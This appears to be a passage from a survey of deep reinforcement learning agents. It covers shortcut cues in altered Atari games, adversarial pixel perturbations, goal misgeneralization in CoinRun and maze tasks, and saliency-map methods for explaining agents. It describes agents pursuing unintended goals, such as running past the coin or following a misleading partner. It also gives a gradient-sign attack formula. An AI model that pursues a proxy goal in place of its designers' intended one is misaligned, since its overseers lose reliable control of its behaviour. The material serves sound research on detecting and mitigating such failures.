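The black cars come closest to testing unfamiliar pixels alone, because the road and the traffic behave as before. The agents kept about three quarters of the achievable score, so new colours hurt their performance in this game but didn't make it collapse. When all the cars travelled at one speed, each car looked normal but the pattern of movement was new, and the agents' scores fell by about the same amount.

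A large drop in score when a game is modified doesn't prove that an agent relied on a shortcut. In Boxing, an agent that has learned to punch with both arms loses a legitimate skill when one arm stops working. The average score of the people in the study also fell, from 0.6 to −12.8. The agent's failure to adapt is a weakness, but its original policy didn't rely on anything irrelevant to the task.

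The drop to zero in Kangaroo is among the least informative results in the table, although it looks the most damning. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points. The researchers explain that the agents had never received the reward for reaching the top. Without the monkeys, they had no source of points they knew how to use. Agents trained on the version without monkeys also scored zero, so we can't tell from the drop which cues the original agents used. Donkey Kong without its barrels gave the same pair of zeros.

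The Ms. Pac-Man result lies between these. *HackAtari* interprets it as evidence that the agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. This is plausible, since every original game begins in the same maze and a retrained agent does well in the new one. But the new maze also puts walls in unfamiliar places all over the screen, which could itself explain the result. Recolouring the original maze would help separate these explanations, because a remembered route would still work there.

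For Pong the case is much stronger, because researchers named the cue in advance and disrupted it in two ways. Hiding the opponent removes the cue but also produces a screen that the agent has never seen. The lazy opponent leaves both paddles and the ball on the screen, drawn as usual, but breaks the link between them. It also makes scoring easier. Both changes greatly lowered the agents' scores despite having different side effects, so reliance on the opponent explains the results better than either side effect does. Against the lazy opponent, the agents still won about 8 points in a typical game (a score of −12.6), compared with about 1 for random play, which again suggests that they hadn't ignored the ball completely.

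A more informative test would track the position of the agent's paddle as well as the score. If an experimenter holds the opponent's paddle near the top of the screen, an agent that copies the opponent's movements should keep its own paddle there too, wherever the ball goes. There would be no particular reason for the paddle to go there if the agent were only confused by the unusual screen.

Another useful control is to change something irrelevant by the same amount. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in Breakout. One change recolours the bricks, and the other recolours the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. If agents failed only because the pixels were unfamiliar, both changes should reduce performance by a similar amount. The experiment tests ten agents for each of four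 algorithms, including DQN and PPO, after every million training steps, so it can also show whether an agent's sensitivity to a colour appears early or develops later.

### Simpler games and human players

Most robustness tests make a task harder, so even a good player may do worse. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by making games easier, or by changing them in ways that should hardly matter. One variation of Freeway stops all the cars, and one of Space Invaders shifts the player's shields by one to three pixels. A player who understood the original game should do at least as well in these versions, so a drop in score can't be due to greater difficulty.

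They tested agents trained with several algorithms and compared them with people. After exclusions, the human analysis covered 128 of the 160 people who completed the study. (The paper also gives an unexplained figure of 134.) Some agents were trained with IMPALA, an algorithm that learns probabilities for actions, as PPO does. The Impala encoder is named after it. IMPALA agents lost more than half their performance on 10 of 15 games, while people improved on 13.

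This is good evidence that the agents learned something narrower than what people learn from the same games, but weaker evidence that they relied on shortcuts. The human results show that a variation is easier for people, who already know that a stationary car is less dangerous than a moving one. An agent trained only on Freeway has no experience with stationary cars. It could fail because nothing in its training determined what to do there, even if its decisions had always depended on the right objects. To call the failure a shortcut, we need to identify the cue the agent used and show that its behaviour follows that cue.

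Shifting the shields is a better test for shortcuts than stopping the cars, because it leaves the strategy, the enemies and nearly all of the picture unchanged. An agent that does much worse after a shift of one pixel has probably tied its actions to exact positions on the screen, as it would if it had memorised a sequence of moves. Stopping the cars changes the game much more, so an agent could fail for more than one reason.

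The results also differ between algorithms. On the study's project page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) give two examples of simple tasks on which agents fail: crossing the road in Freeway when the cars are stopped, and catching the ball in Pong when the opponent is easier to beat. IMPALA largely avoided both failures. Its average score rose from 33 to 35 with the cars stopped and fell from 9 to 6 in the changed Pong. So an agent can learn Pong from images without becoming as dependent on the opponent as the PPO agents were. It is unclear from the scores whether IMPALA follows the ball or uses the opponent in some way that still works after this change.

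Comparing changes in score can also hide how well people and agents play. People's average score in Pong rose from −15.2 to −12.2, so they lost badly in both versions, while IMPALA still beat its opponent after its score dropped. In the smaller human comparison in *HackAtari*, people scored −12.2 against the lazy opponent and the supposedly broken PPO agents scored −12.6, so even after losing a great deal of skill, the agents played about as well as the people.

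Practice may explain part of the human improvement. In *HackAtari*, people's average score in Freeway rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when all the cars turned black, although a change of colour shouldn't make the road easier to cross. The players had trained on the original game and may still have been improving. Chance could also explain the rise, since some games had as few as three players. The 2025 study tested many more people, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does less to rule out practice.

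All of these agents learned a single game from scratch, so the results don't carry over to general-purpose models, which learn from huge collections of text and images before they see the game. Looking for shortcuts in those models would also require a different test, one that separates the effect of the changed game from that of the prompt's wording. Fu and colleagues report that, in some Atari games, a small instruction about staying alive can change both a vision-language model's behaviour and its score.

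### Smaller changes to the image

Researchers had shown years earlier that a policy can fail after changes much smaller than a missing paddle. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied a method from image classification to Atari agents. It starts from the action that the network currently prefers and works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would lower the network's preference for that action. It then shifts every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

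$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $J$ is a measure of error that grows as the network moves away from its preferred action, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the change. When $\epsilon$ is small, a person can't see the change, but the scores of agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms still fell sharply. Changes calculated on a different network trained for the same game often worked too, so the attacker didn't need access to the agent's own network.

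The method behind these *adversarial perturbations* searches for roughly the worst small change anyone could make to an image, which ordinary play would almost never produce. Its success shows that certain small changes can disrupt the policy, but unlike the Pong tests, it doesn't identify an object or pattern that the agent normally relies on. An agent that follows the ball perfectly in every real game could still be vulnerable to such an attack.

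In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this fragility by adding a training penalty for policies whose output changes when the input changes slightly. The resulting agents were harder to attack. The penalty probably would not fix the Pong shortcut, because it covers only slight changes, and moving a paddle across the screen changes the image a lot. Penalizing responses to all large changes would not work either, because a good policy should respond to some of them.

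*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examines agents that base their actions on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the game's rules but correlate with progress in the training levels. In the game Sonic, for example, saliency maps highlighted the timer and background objects. When a level always unfolds the same way, the timer is a fair guide to where the player is and so to what comes next.

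To study the effect in isolation, they described each observation as a combination of two parts:

$$\text{observation} = h\left(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\right)$$

The true state of the game is $s$, $f$ supplies the information that matters, and $g_\theta$ supplies the irrelevant part, such as the background. Only $\theta$ differs from level to level, while the rules and $f$ stay the same. So if an agent does well on its training levels and badly on new ones, the change in $g_\theta$ must be responsible. This setup rules out new dynamics as an explanation, which the *HackAtari* variations often can't do.

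A test like this would miss the Pong shortcut. Training on enough levels with different backgrounds should weaken an agent's reliance on the background, because it stops being a useful guide. But the opponent in Pong follows the ball in every game, so training or testing the agent on thousands of new backgrounds would leave the link between the opponent's movement and the ball's intact. To find the shortcut, somebody has to suspect that the agent relies on the opponent and change how the opponent behaves.

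Newer tools make such changes easier. *JAXtari* (2026), motivated partly by findings about shortcuts, provides an Atari environment that gives researchers access to the game logic, the list of objects and the drawing code. An experimenter who wants an opponent that ignores the ball can edit the opponent's rule directly, without having to find a memory cell where an edit would take effect.

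## Agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal

When researchers hid the opponent in Pong, the agents could no longer return the ball. An agent can also fail in a changed game while playing as skilfully as before, because it pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This is called *goal misgeneralization*.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still found its way around the obstacles, but it followed the partner and repeatedly lost points. This was worse than getting stuck, because an agent that did nothing would have lost no points.

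Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. The Kangaroo agents that punched monkeys instead of climbing were doing what they were rewarded for. In goal misgeneralization the reward is correct, but the agent scores badly on it once the setting changes.

### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, using altered Procgen games. The researchers trained PPO agents with an Impala encoder, usually on 100,000 levels, and then changed the levels.

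The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still got past the obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

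An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the real coin more often than that, so seeing it may have had some effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

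An agent that runs to the end of the level could be heading for the wall where the coin used to be, or just heading right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. An agent navigating to the coin's original location, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, would have stopped at the wall. The value function's estimate, by contrast, was highest when the player stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they shared most of a network.

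In the second game, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was not a cue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour, and the training levels did not distinguish between the two.

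In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display.

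### Why the training reward can't decide

Two CoinRun policies could both survive any level but pursue different goals. "Get the coin" goes wherever the coin is, while "go right" runs to the end of the level and collects a coin only if it is on the way. When the coin is at the end, both policies take the same actions on the same screens and earn the same 10 points. Discounting doesn't change this, because with the $\gamma$ of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a coin 100 steps away adds about 9.05 to either policy's return. Their average returns over 100,000 such levels are also the same, so the reward doesn't favour either policy.

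Now suppose that the designers move the coin in a share $p$ of the training levels, and that "go right" misses a fraction $m$ of the moved coins:

$$\text{average reward of "get the coin"} = 10, \qquad \text{average reward of "go right"} = 10\,(1 - pm)$$

If $p$ is 2% and $m$ is one half, "go right" averages 9.9 points, only 0.1 less than always getting the coin. But on each level where "go right" misses the coin, the difference is 10 points. Only those levels reward getting the coin more than going right.

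### Why the agent learns one goal and not the other

When two policies earn the same reward, which one an agent learns depends on its *inductive biases*, meaning its built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and on chance, including the network's random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it relies on simpler features than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. For example, an agent can go right without recognising a coin, and it picks up keys more often than it opens chests when chests are hard to reach. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them directly.

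Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of the preference for yellow gems. They found that the original test was flawed because shrinking the picture for the network made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most agents trained on a yellow line still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others that differed only in their random seeds still chose the gem.

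The likely reason is how the image encodes colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in the green grid, but not in the red grid, where the yellow gem is the closer match.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. Roughly half the agents chose each colour. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the choice of colour grid explains much of the original result but not all of it.

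Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a different maze, so agents do not always prefer colour. They also trained agents on one goal and then another, and features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage. The levels an agent is currently training on may therefore not be enough to explain what it pursues.

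They then tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. Their model gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training changes those values. After they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

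### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues trained other CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and a higher percentage reduced it further.

Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level. This result, averaged over ten training runs, is surprising because they had never trained with a coin in the other 80%. Perhaps once "go right" misses some coins, the easiest policy to learn is one that recognises the coin, and that policy also works in the rest of the level.

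The maze needed more variation in where the cheese was placed. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region around the upper right corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

These remedies work if the designer knows what to vary. Moving the coin is an obvious idea once somebody has seen an agent run past it. In a more complicated task, many features stay the same throughout training, and any of them could be part of the goal the agent has learned.

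### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proposed a way to find the useful levels without knowing the substitute goal in advance. It relies on *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

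Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. In CoinRun, ignoring discounting, the policy "go right" has regret 0 when the coin is at the end of the level and regret 10 when the coin has been moved and the agent misses it.

Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the real and substitute goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the substitute goal then has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best. Training is never perfect, so it may stop at any policy whose average return is within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, training may stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

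Minimax regret replaces the fixed mix with the worst mix for the current policy:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

$\Lambda$ is a mix of levels that an adversary chooses to maximize regret. If the agent ignores moved cheese, the adversary will choose levels where the cheese has moved, however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every mix of the available levels.

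In practice, the adversary is a program that stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A more advanced version also edits these levels to make similar ones. The researchers tested both versions in simple games like those of Langosco and colleagues. The agents in these tests received small grids marking the walls and objects, so the results may not carry over to agents that act from pixels.

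With ordinary training, agents learned the right goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests only once about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In a third game, where the cheese normally lay on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%. The editing version, when given the exact regret, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

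However, the exact regret is usually unknown because it depends on the best possible return. The practical estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. In keys and chests, an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret is too low and the adversary neglects these levels. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental challenge, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reduce them.

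The method has other limits:

- The adversary has to be able to find or create levels where the goals conflict. When the ordinary mix contained none, the method worked only if its edits could produce them.
- The reward has to be correct on these unusual levels.
- The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. In CoinRun the view follows the player, so the coin may be off the screen. No policy can then always match one that knows where the coin is, and the adversary may concentrate on regret that training can't remove.

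If no such levels are available before deployment, the agent could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies this in CoinRun by comparing how often agents reach the coin with how often they ask for help.

### Does the agent really have a goal?

Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, without requiring a desire or an internal representation of the goal. By their definition, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in that setting. The term can therefore apply to the CoinRun agent even if, as one might object, it has no aim at all, only a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way. For a case to count as pursuing the wrong goal, they also require that the agent still be able to pursue the intended one, which rules out cases where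 it has lost the skill.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is heading for some target or if it is a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to what is in front of it. They constructed paths in a small grid, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong target were goal-directed, and about 0.07 for paths that imitated a loss of skill. But these paths didn't come from trained networks, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward without specifying what counts as low.

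The maze supports the word "goal" better than CoinRun does. A habit of moving right explains most of what the CoinRun agent did, but the mouse needs a different route to the corner in each maze, so it is more useful to predict its behaviour from its destination than from a list of moves. Finding out whether the network represents that destination internally requires experiments inside the network.

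Brown and Young tested whether agents' preferences are consistent enough to predict new choices. They put 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects. They then used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence of a stable pattern, though all the agents used the same network design and training algorithm.

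People can misdescribe an agent's behaviour even when it is consistent. Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, although "it goes for yellow things" had seemed a good description of the agents after the original maze test.

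## Marking the parts of the image that affect an action

The experiments on Pong and CoinRun worked because somebody already suspected which object the agent relied on. Researchers usually look for possible cues with saliency maps, because a bright patch in an unexpected place can point to one nobody had thought of. But they measure a patch's effect on the network's output in several ways, which can give different results for the same screen.

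### Gradients and blurs

The simplest method calculates a gradient for every pixel:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $f(x)$ is one of the network's outputs for image $x$, and the gradient measures how fast that output changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The result is a *Jacobian saliency map*, named after the Jacobian, a table of such gradients. The map takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels.

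*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) found Jacobian maps hard to interpret. These maps are built from gradients, which describe the effect of tiny changes to pixels, and the changes with the largest effect often don't resemble anything that could happen in the game. Adversarial perturbations exploit the same sensitivity to tiny pixel changes.

They proposed blurring one small patch of the screen at a time:

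$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

$I$ is the current screen, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it, so only that area becomes blurry. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the blur smears the ball and leaves the network less certain of its position. The method then measures how much the policy and the value function change:

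$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \right\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( V(I) - V(I') \right)^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the network's raw scores for the actions, before it turns them into probabilities, and $V$ is its value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues centred a patch on every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes about 256 blurred copies of an 80 by 80 screen. They coloured the policy map blue and the value map red.

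### Which action does the patch affect?

The policy formula adds up changes over all the actions, so a patch can light up without having much to do with the action the agent chose. Iyer and colleagues used a more specific measure. Their method finds whole objects by matching them to stored pictures, paints over each one with the background colour, and records how much the value of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls:

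$$S = Q(s,\hat{a}) - Q(s',\hat{a})$$

where $s$ is the original screen and $s'$ the changed one.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, argued that both measures highlight irrelevant things. In one of their examples, the chess program Stockfish moved a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen had no part in the trap, but removing it changed the value of every move, so both measures marked it as important. Removing a certain black pawn, which also had no part in the trap, changed the policy by making a different bishop move more attractive.

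Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to exclude both kinds of effect. It first turns the action values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

This is the *specificity* part. For *relevance*, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, calculates the shares of the remaining actions in the same way, and compares them before and after the change. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart:

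$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

#### An example with three actions

Suppose an agent values "up" at 2, "stay" at 1 and "down" at 0, so it goes up. The share of "up" is 0.67, and when only the other two actions are counted, "stay" has a share of 0.73 and "down" 0.27. An experimenter erases three objects in turn: a bonus light that makes every action worth more, the ball, and an obstacle below the paddle. The table compares the scores, with the squared-difference formula applied to the action values.

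| Erased object | New values (up, stay, down) | Squared difference | Fall in value of "up" | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus light | 1, 0, −1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Obstacle | 2, 0, 2 | 2.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The squared difference ranks the ball last, although the ball is the only object whose removal makes the agent prefer another action. The fall in value ranks the ball first but gives the bonus light a high score, even though the light doesn't affect the choice of action. SARFA also ranks the ball first and gives the light a score of zero.

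Removing the obstacle leaves the value of "up" unchanged but makes "down" equally good, so the obstacle is a large part of why the agent prefers up to down. SARFA lowers the obstacle's score because removing it affects other actions, but the reduction is small here, since the score would have been only 0.33 with $K$ at 1. Whether the obstacle belongs in the explanation depends on whether we are asking "why up?" or "why up and not down?".

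SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the values. If all the values in the example were a tenth as large, an agent that always takes the best action would behave identically, but the ball's score would drop from 0.53 to 0.07.

#### Helping people versus describing the agent

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps. They solved 41% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues and 25% with those of Iyer and colleagues, so a bad map may be worse than no map. Puri and colleagues describe the method of Iyer and colleagues as slightly better than no map, but their own figures show the opposite.

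This is good evidence that SARFA picks out pieces that matter for a strong move. It is weaker evidence that SARFA describes what an agent computes, since a map that marked the right pieces would help players whether or not the agent had used those pieces. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) makes a similar objection to another test of SARFA, which compared its maps with pieces that chess experts had marked.

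Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits, which apply to most methods that remove things. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters. It can also create impossible positions, such as Pong without a paddle. These methods also usually change one thing at a time, so they can miss the importance of two objects that carry the same information. If a network can get the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, erasing only one may change little, and both may look unimportant.

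### What the blur maps revealed

Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, which, like PPO, learns action probabilities and a value function. Their networks received one screen at a time and had a memory to carry information from earlier screens.

The Pong agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. Watching it play, the researchers thought it was luring the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle and hardly anything around the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves.

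Another possible explanation is that the agent had already worked out the ball's path from earlier screens, which it still remembers because the method blurs only the newest one. Such an agent would barely react to a blurred ball, even if its moves depended entirely on where the ball was going. Starting the ball on an unfamiliar path would help separate the two explanations, because an agent repeating a fixed series of moves would then miss the ball.

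In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted a single alien and the agent shot at it. The value map lit up around the alien just before the shot hit. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent was aiming deliberately. Before this, they had been unable to rule out that it was just spraying shots at dense groups. In Breakout, the value map suddenly lit up at one end of the wall when the agent began to dig a tunnel there, and stayed bright for the next 70 frames.

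The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors, which change appearance as the player eats the dots, but not to the ghosts. The researchers therefore checked the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost cost the agent no points. This is a plausible reason for ignoring ghosts, and training again with a penalty would test it.

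#### Planted hints

In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what the agents relied on. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, with one pixel lit to show the action a strong agent would take. They then trained new agents to copy the strong agent, some with these hints and others, as controls, with random ones. By the end, all the agents played at human level or better, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and the hint pixels stood out for the agents trained with useful hints.

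They also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. At first, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the hint-reliant agent. After they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. Twenty-one correctly named the hint pixels as the hint-reliant agent's main source of information.

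This shows that the maps can reveal a shortcut to people without special training. But hint pixels are an easy case, because they are separate from the game and have no legitimate use. In Pong, the maps misled people because the opponent's paddle looked like something a good player should watch. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing.

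### Maps built into the agent

Some networks produce a map as part of choosing an action. An *attention layer* gives each location in the image a weight and multiplies the network's information about that location by that weight. The weights serve as the map, so researchers don't have to alter the image to get one.

In many such agents the bright spots don't line up with the objects. The network usually calculates its attention weights after several convolutional layers whose windows overlap, so one object can fall into several windows. Stretching the resulting coarse grid back over the screen then puts the highlights slightly out of place. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) showed this in a well-known attention agent by Mott and colleagues. That agent produces several maps at once, and in Space Invaders the highlights on the enemies were too far left in two of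 them, too high in one and too low in the other.

Their remedy, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, begins with convolutional layers whose windows don't overlap. An image of 84 by 84 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 locations, each covering its own square of 6 by 6 pixels. A small network gives location $i$ a score $e_i$, which the attention layer turns into a weight:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}$$

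The weights add up to 1, so more attention to one location means less for the others. The design then adds ordinary overlapping layers, because an agent without them learned less well. Across 57 Atari games, the full design scored about as well as a standard convolutional network with attention, and its highlights fell on the objects.

But Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps mainly by eye, and a sharp map isn't necessarily faithful. The formula never gives a location a weight of zero, so later layers can still use information from dark areas. Information also passes through bright areas, but the map doesn't show what later layers did with it.

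#### A mask for an agent that has already been trained

An attention layer has to be in the network during training. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, wanted a map for existing agents. Their method, SSINet, freezes the agent and trains an additional network to produce a mask $g(s)$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens some parts, and the agent $f$ then acts on the result. Training minimises

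$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert f\left(g(s_i) \odot s_i\right) - a_i \right\rVert^2 + \alpha \left\lVert g(s_i) \right\rVert_1$$

where $a_i$ is the action the agent took on the original image. The first term keeps the agent's actions the same, and the second darkens as much of the image as possible. A larger $\alpha$ gives a darker mask.

Shi and colleagues tested SSINet on an agent that had learned to keep a simulated car in its lane. As they raised $\alpha$, the bright areas shrank towards the inner edges of the lane markings, and disappeared from distant markings before nearby ones. The order in which areas disappear gives a rough ranking of their importance, which most saliency methods can only suggest through the brightness of their colours.

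The agent drove better with the mask than without it on nine of ten road maps. Shi and colleagues count this in favour of the method, and it shows that the bright areas contain enough information to drive well. But removing only what the agent ignored would not have changed its driving. The improvement suggests that the dark areas had been influencing the agent, probably by distracting it, so the mask is better evidence of what the agent needs than of everything it uses.

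On some unfamiliar roads, the mask's bright areas moved from the white line to the surrounding grass and water, and the agent got stuck. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the agent's attention. But the mask network had trained only on the original road, so the mask may also have become unreliable in the new scenery. Researchers could check whether the grass and water caused the failure by recolouring them.

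### Following the maps through training

Most studies look at a few frames from a fully trained agent. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared maps from different stages of training in CoinRun, though mostly by eye. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* turns the maps into numbers. It mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer, giving larger shares to units that contributed more, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. The researchers add up the shares of the pixels in each object and average the totals over 50 images. They use the same images throughout training, so any change in an object's share must come from the network.

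In Breakout, with all four algorithms, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell early in training while those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. Later, the bricks' share rose back to about 60% of the total in DQN and a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in PPO and a related algorithm, A2C. QR-DQN, PPO and A2C all reached scores of about 400, so the difference would not have been apparent from their scores alone.

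If these shares reflect what the agents rely on, recolouring the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more than PPO and A2C, and it did. At times during training, the recolouring wiped out nearly all of DQN's and QR-DQN's score, but it hardly affected PPO and A2C. The control change, to the score display and the wall above the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is some of the best evidence that saliency can predict behaviour, because the maps showed both which agents were vulnerable and which object to change. Three other saliency methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks. The researchers attribute part of this reliance to replay memory, which, of the four algorithms, only these two use.

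The same study trained agents on versions of Pong with a second ball. In one version the second ball was worthless, and in another the agent earned a reward for hitting it back. The researchers then tested the trained agents in situations where they could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes went after it.

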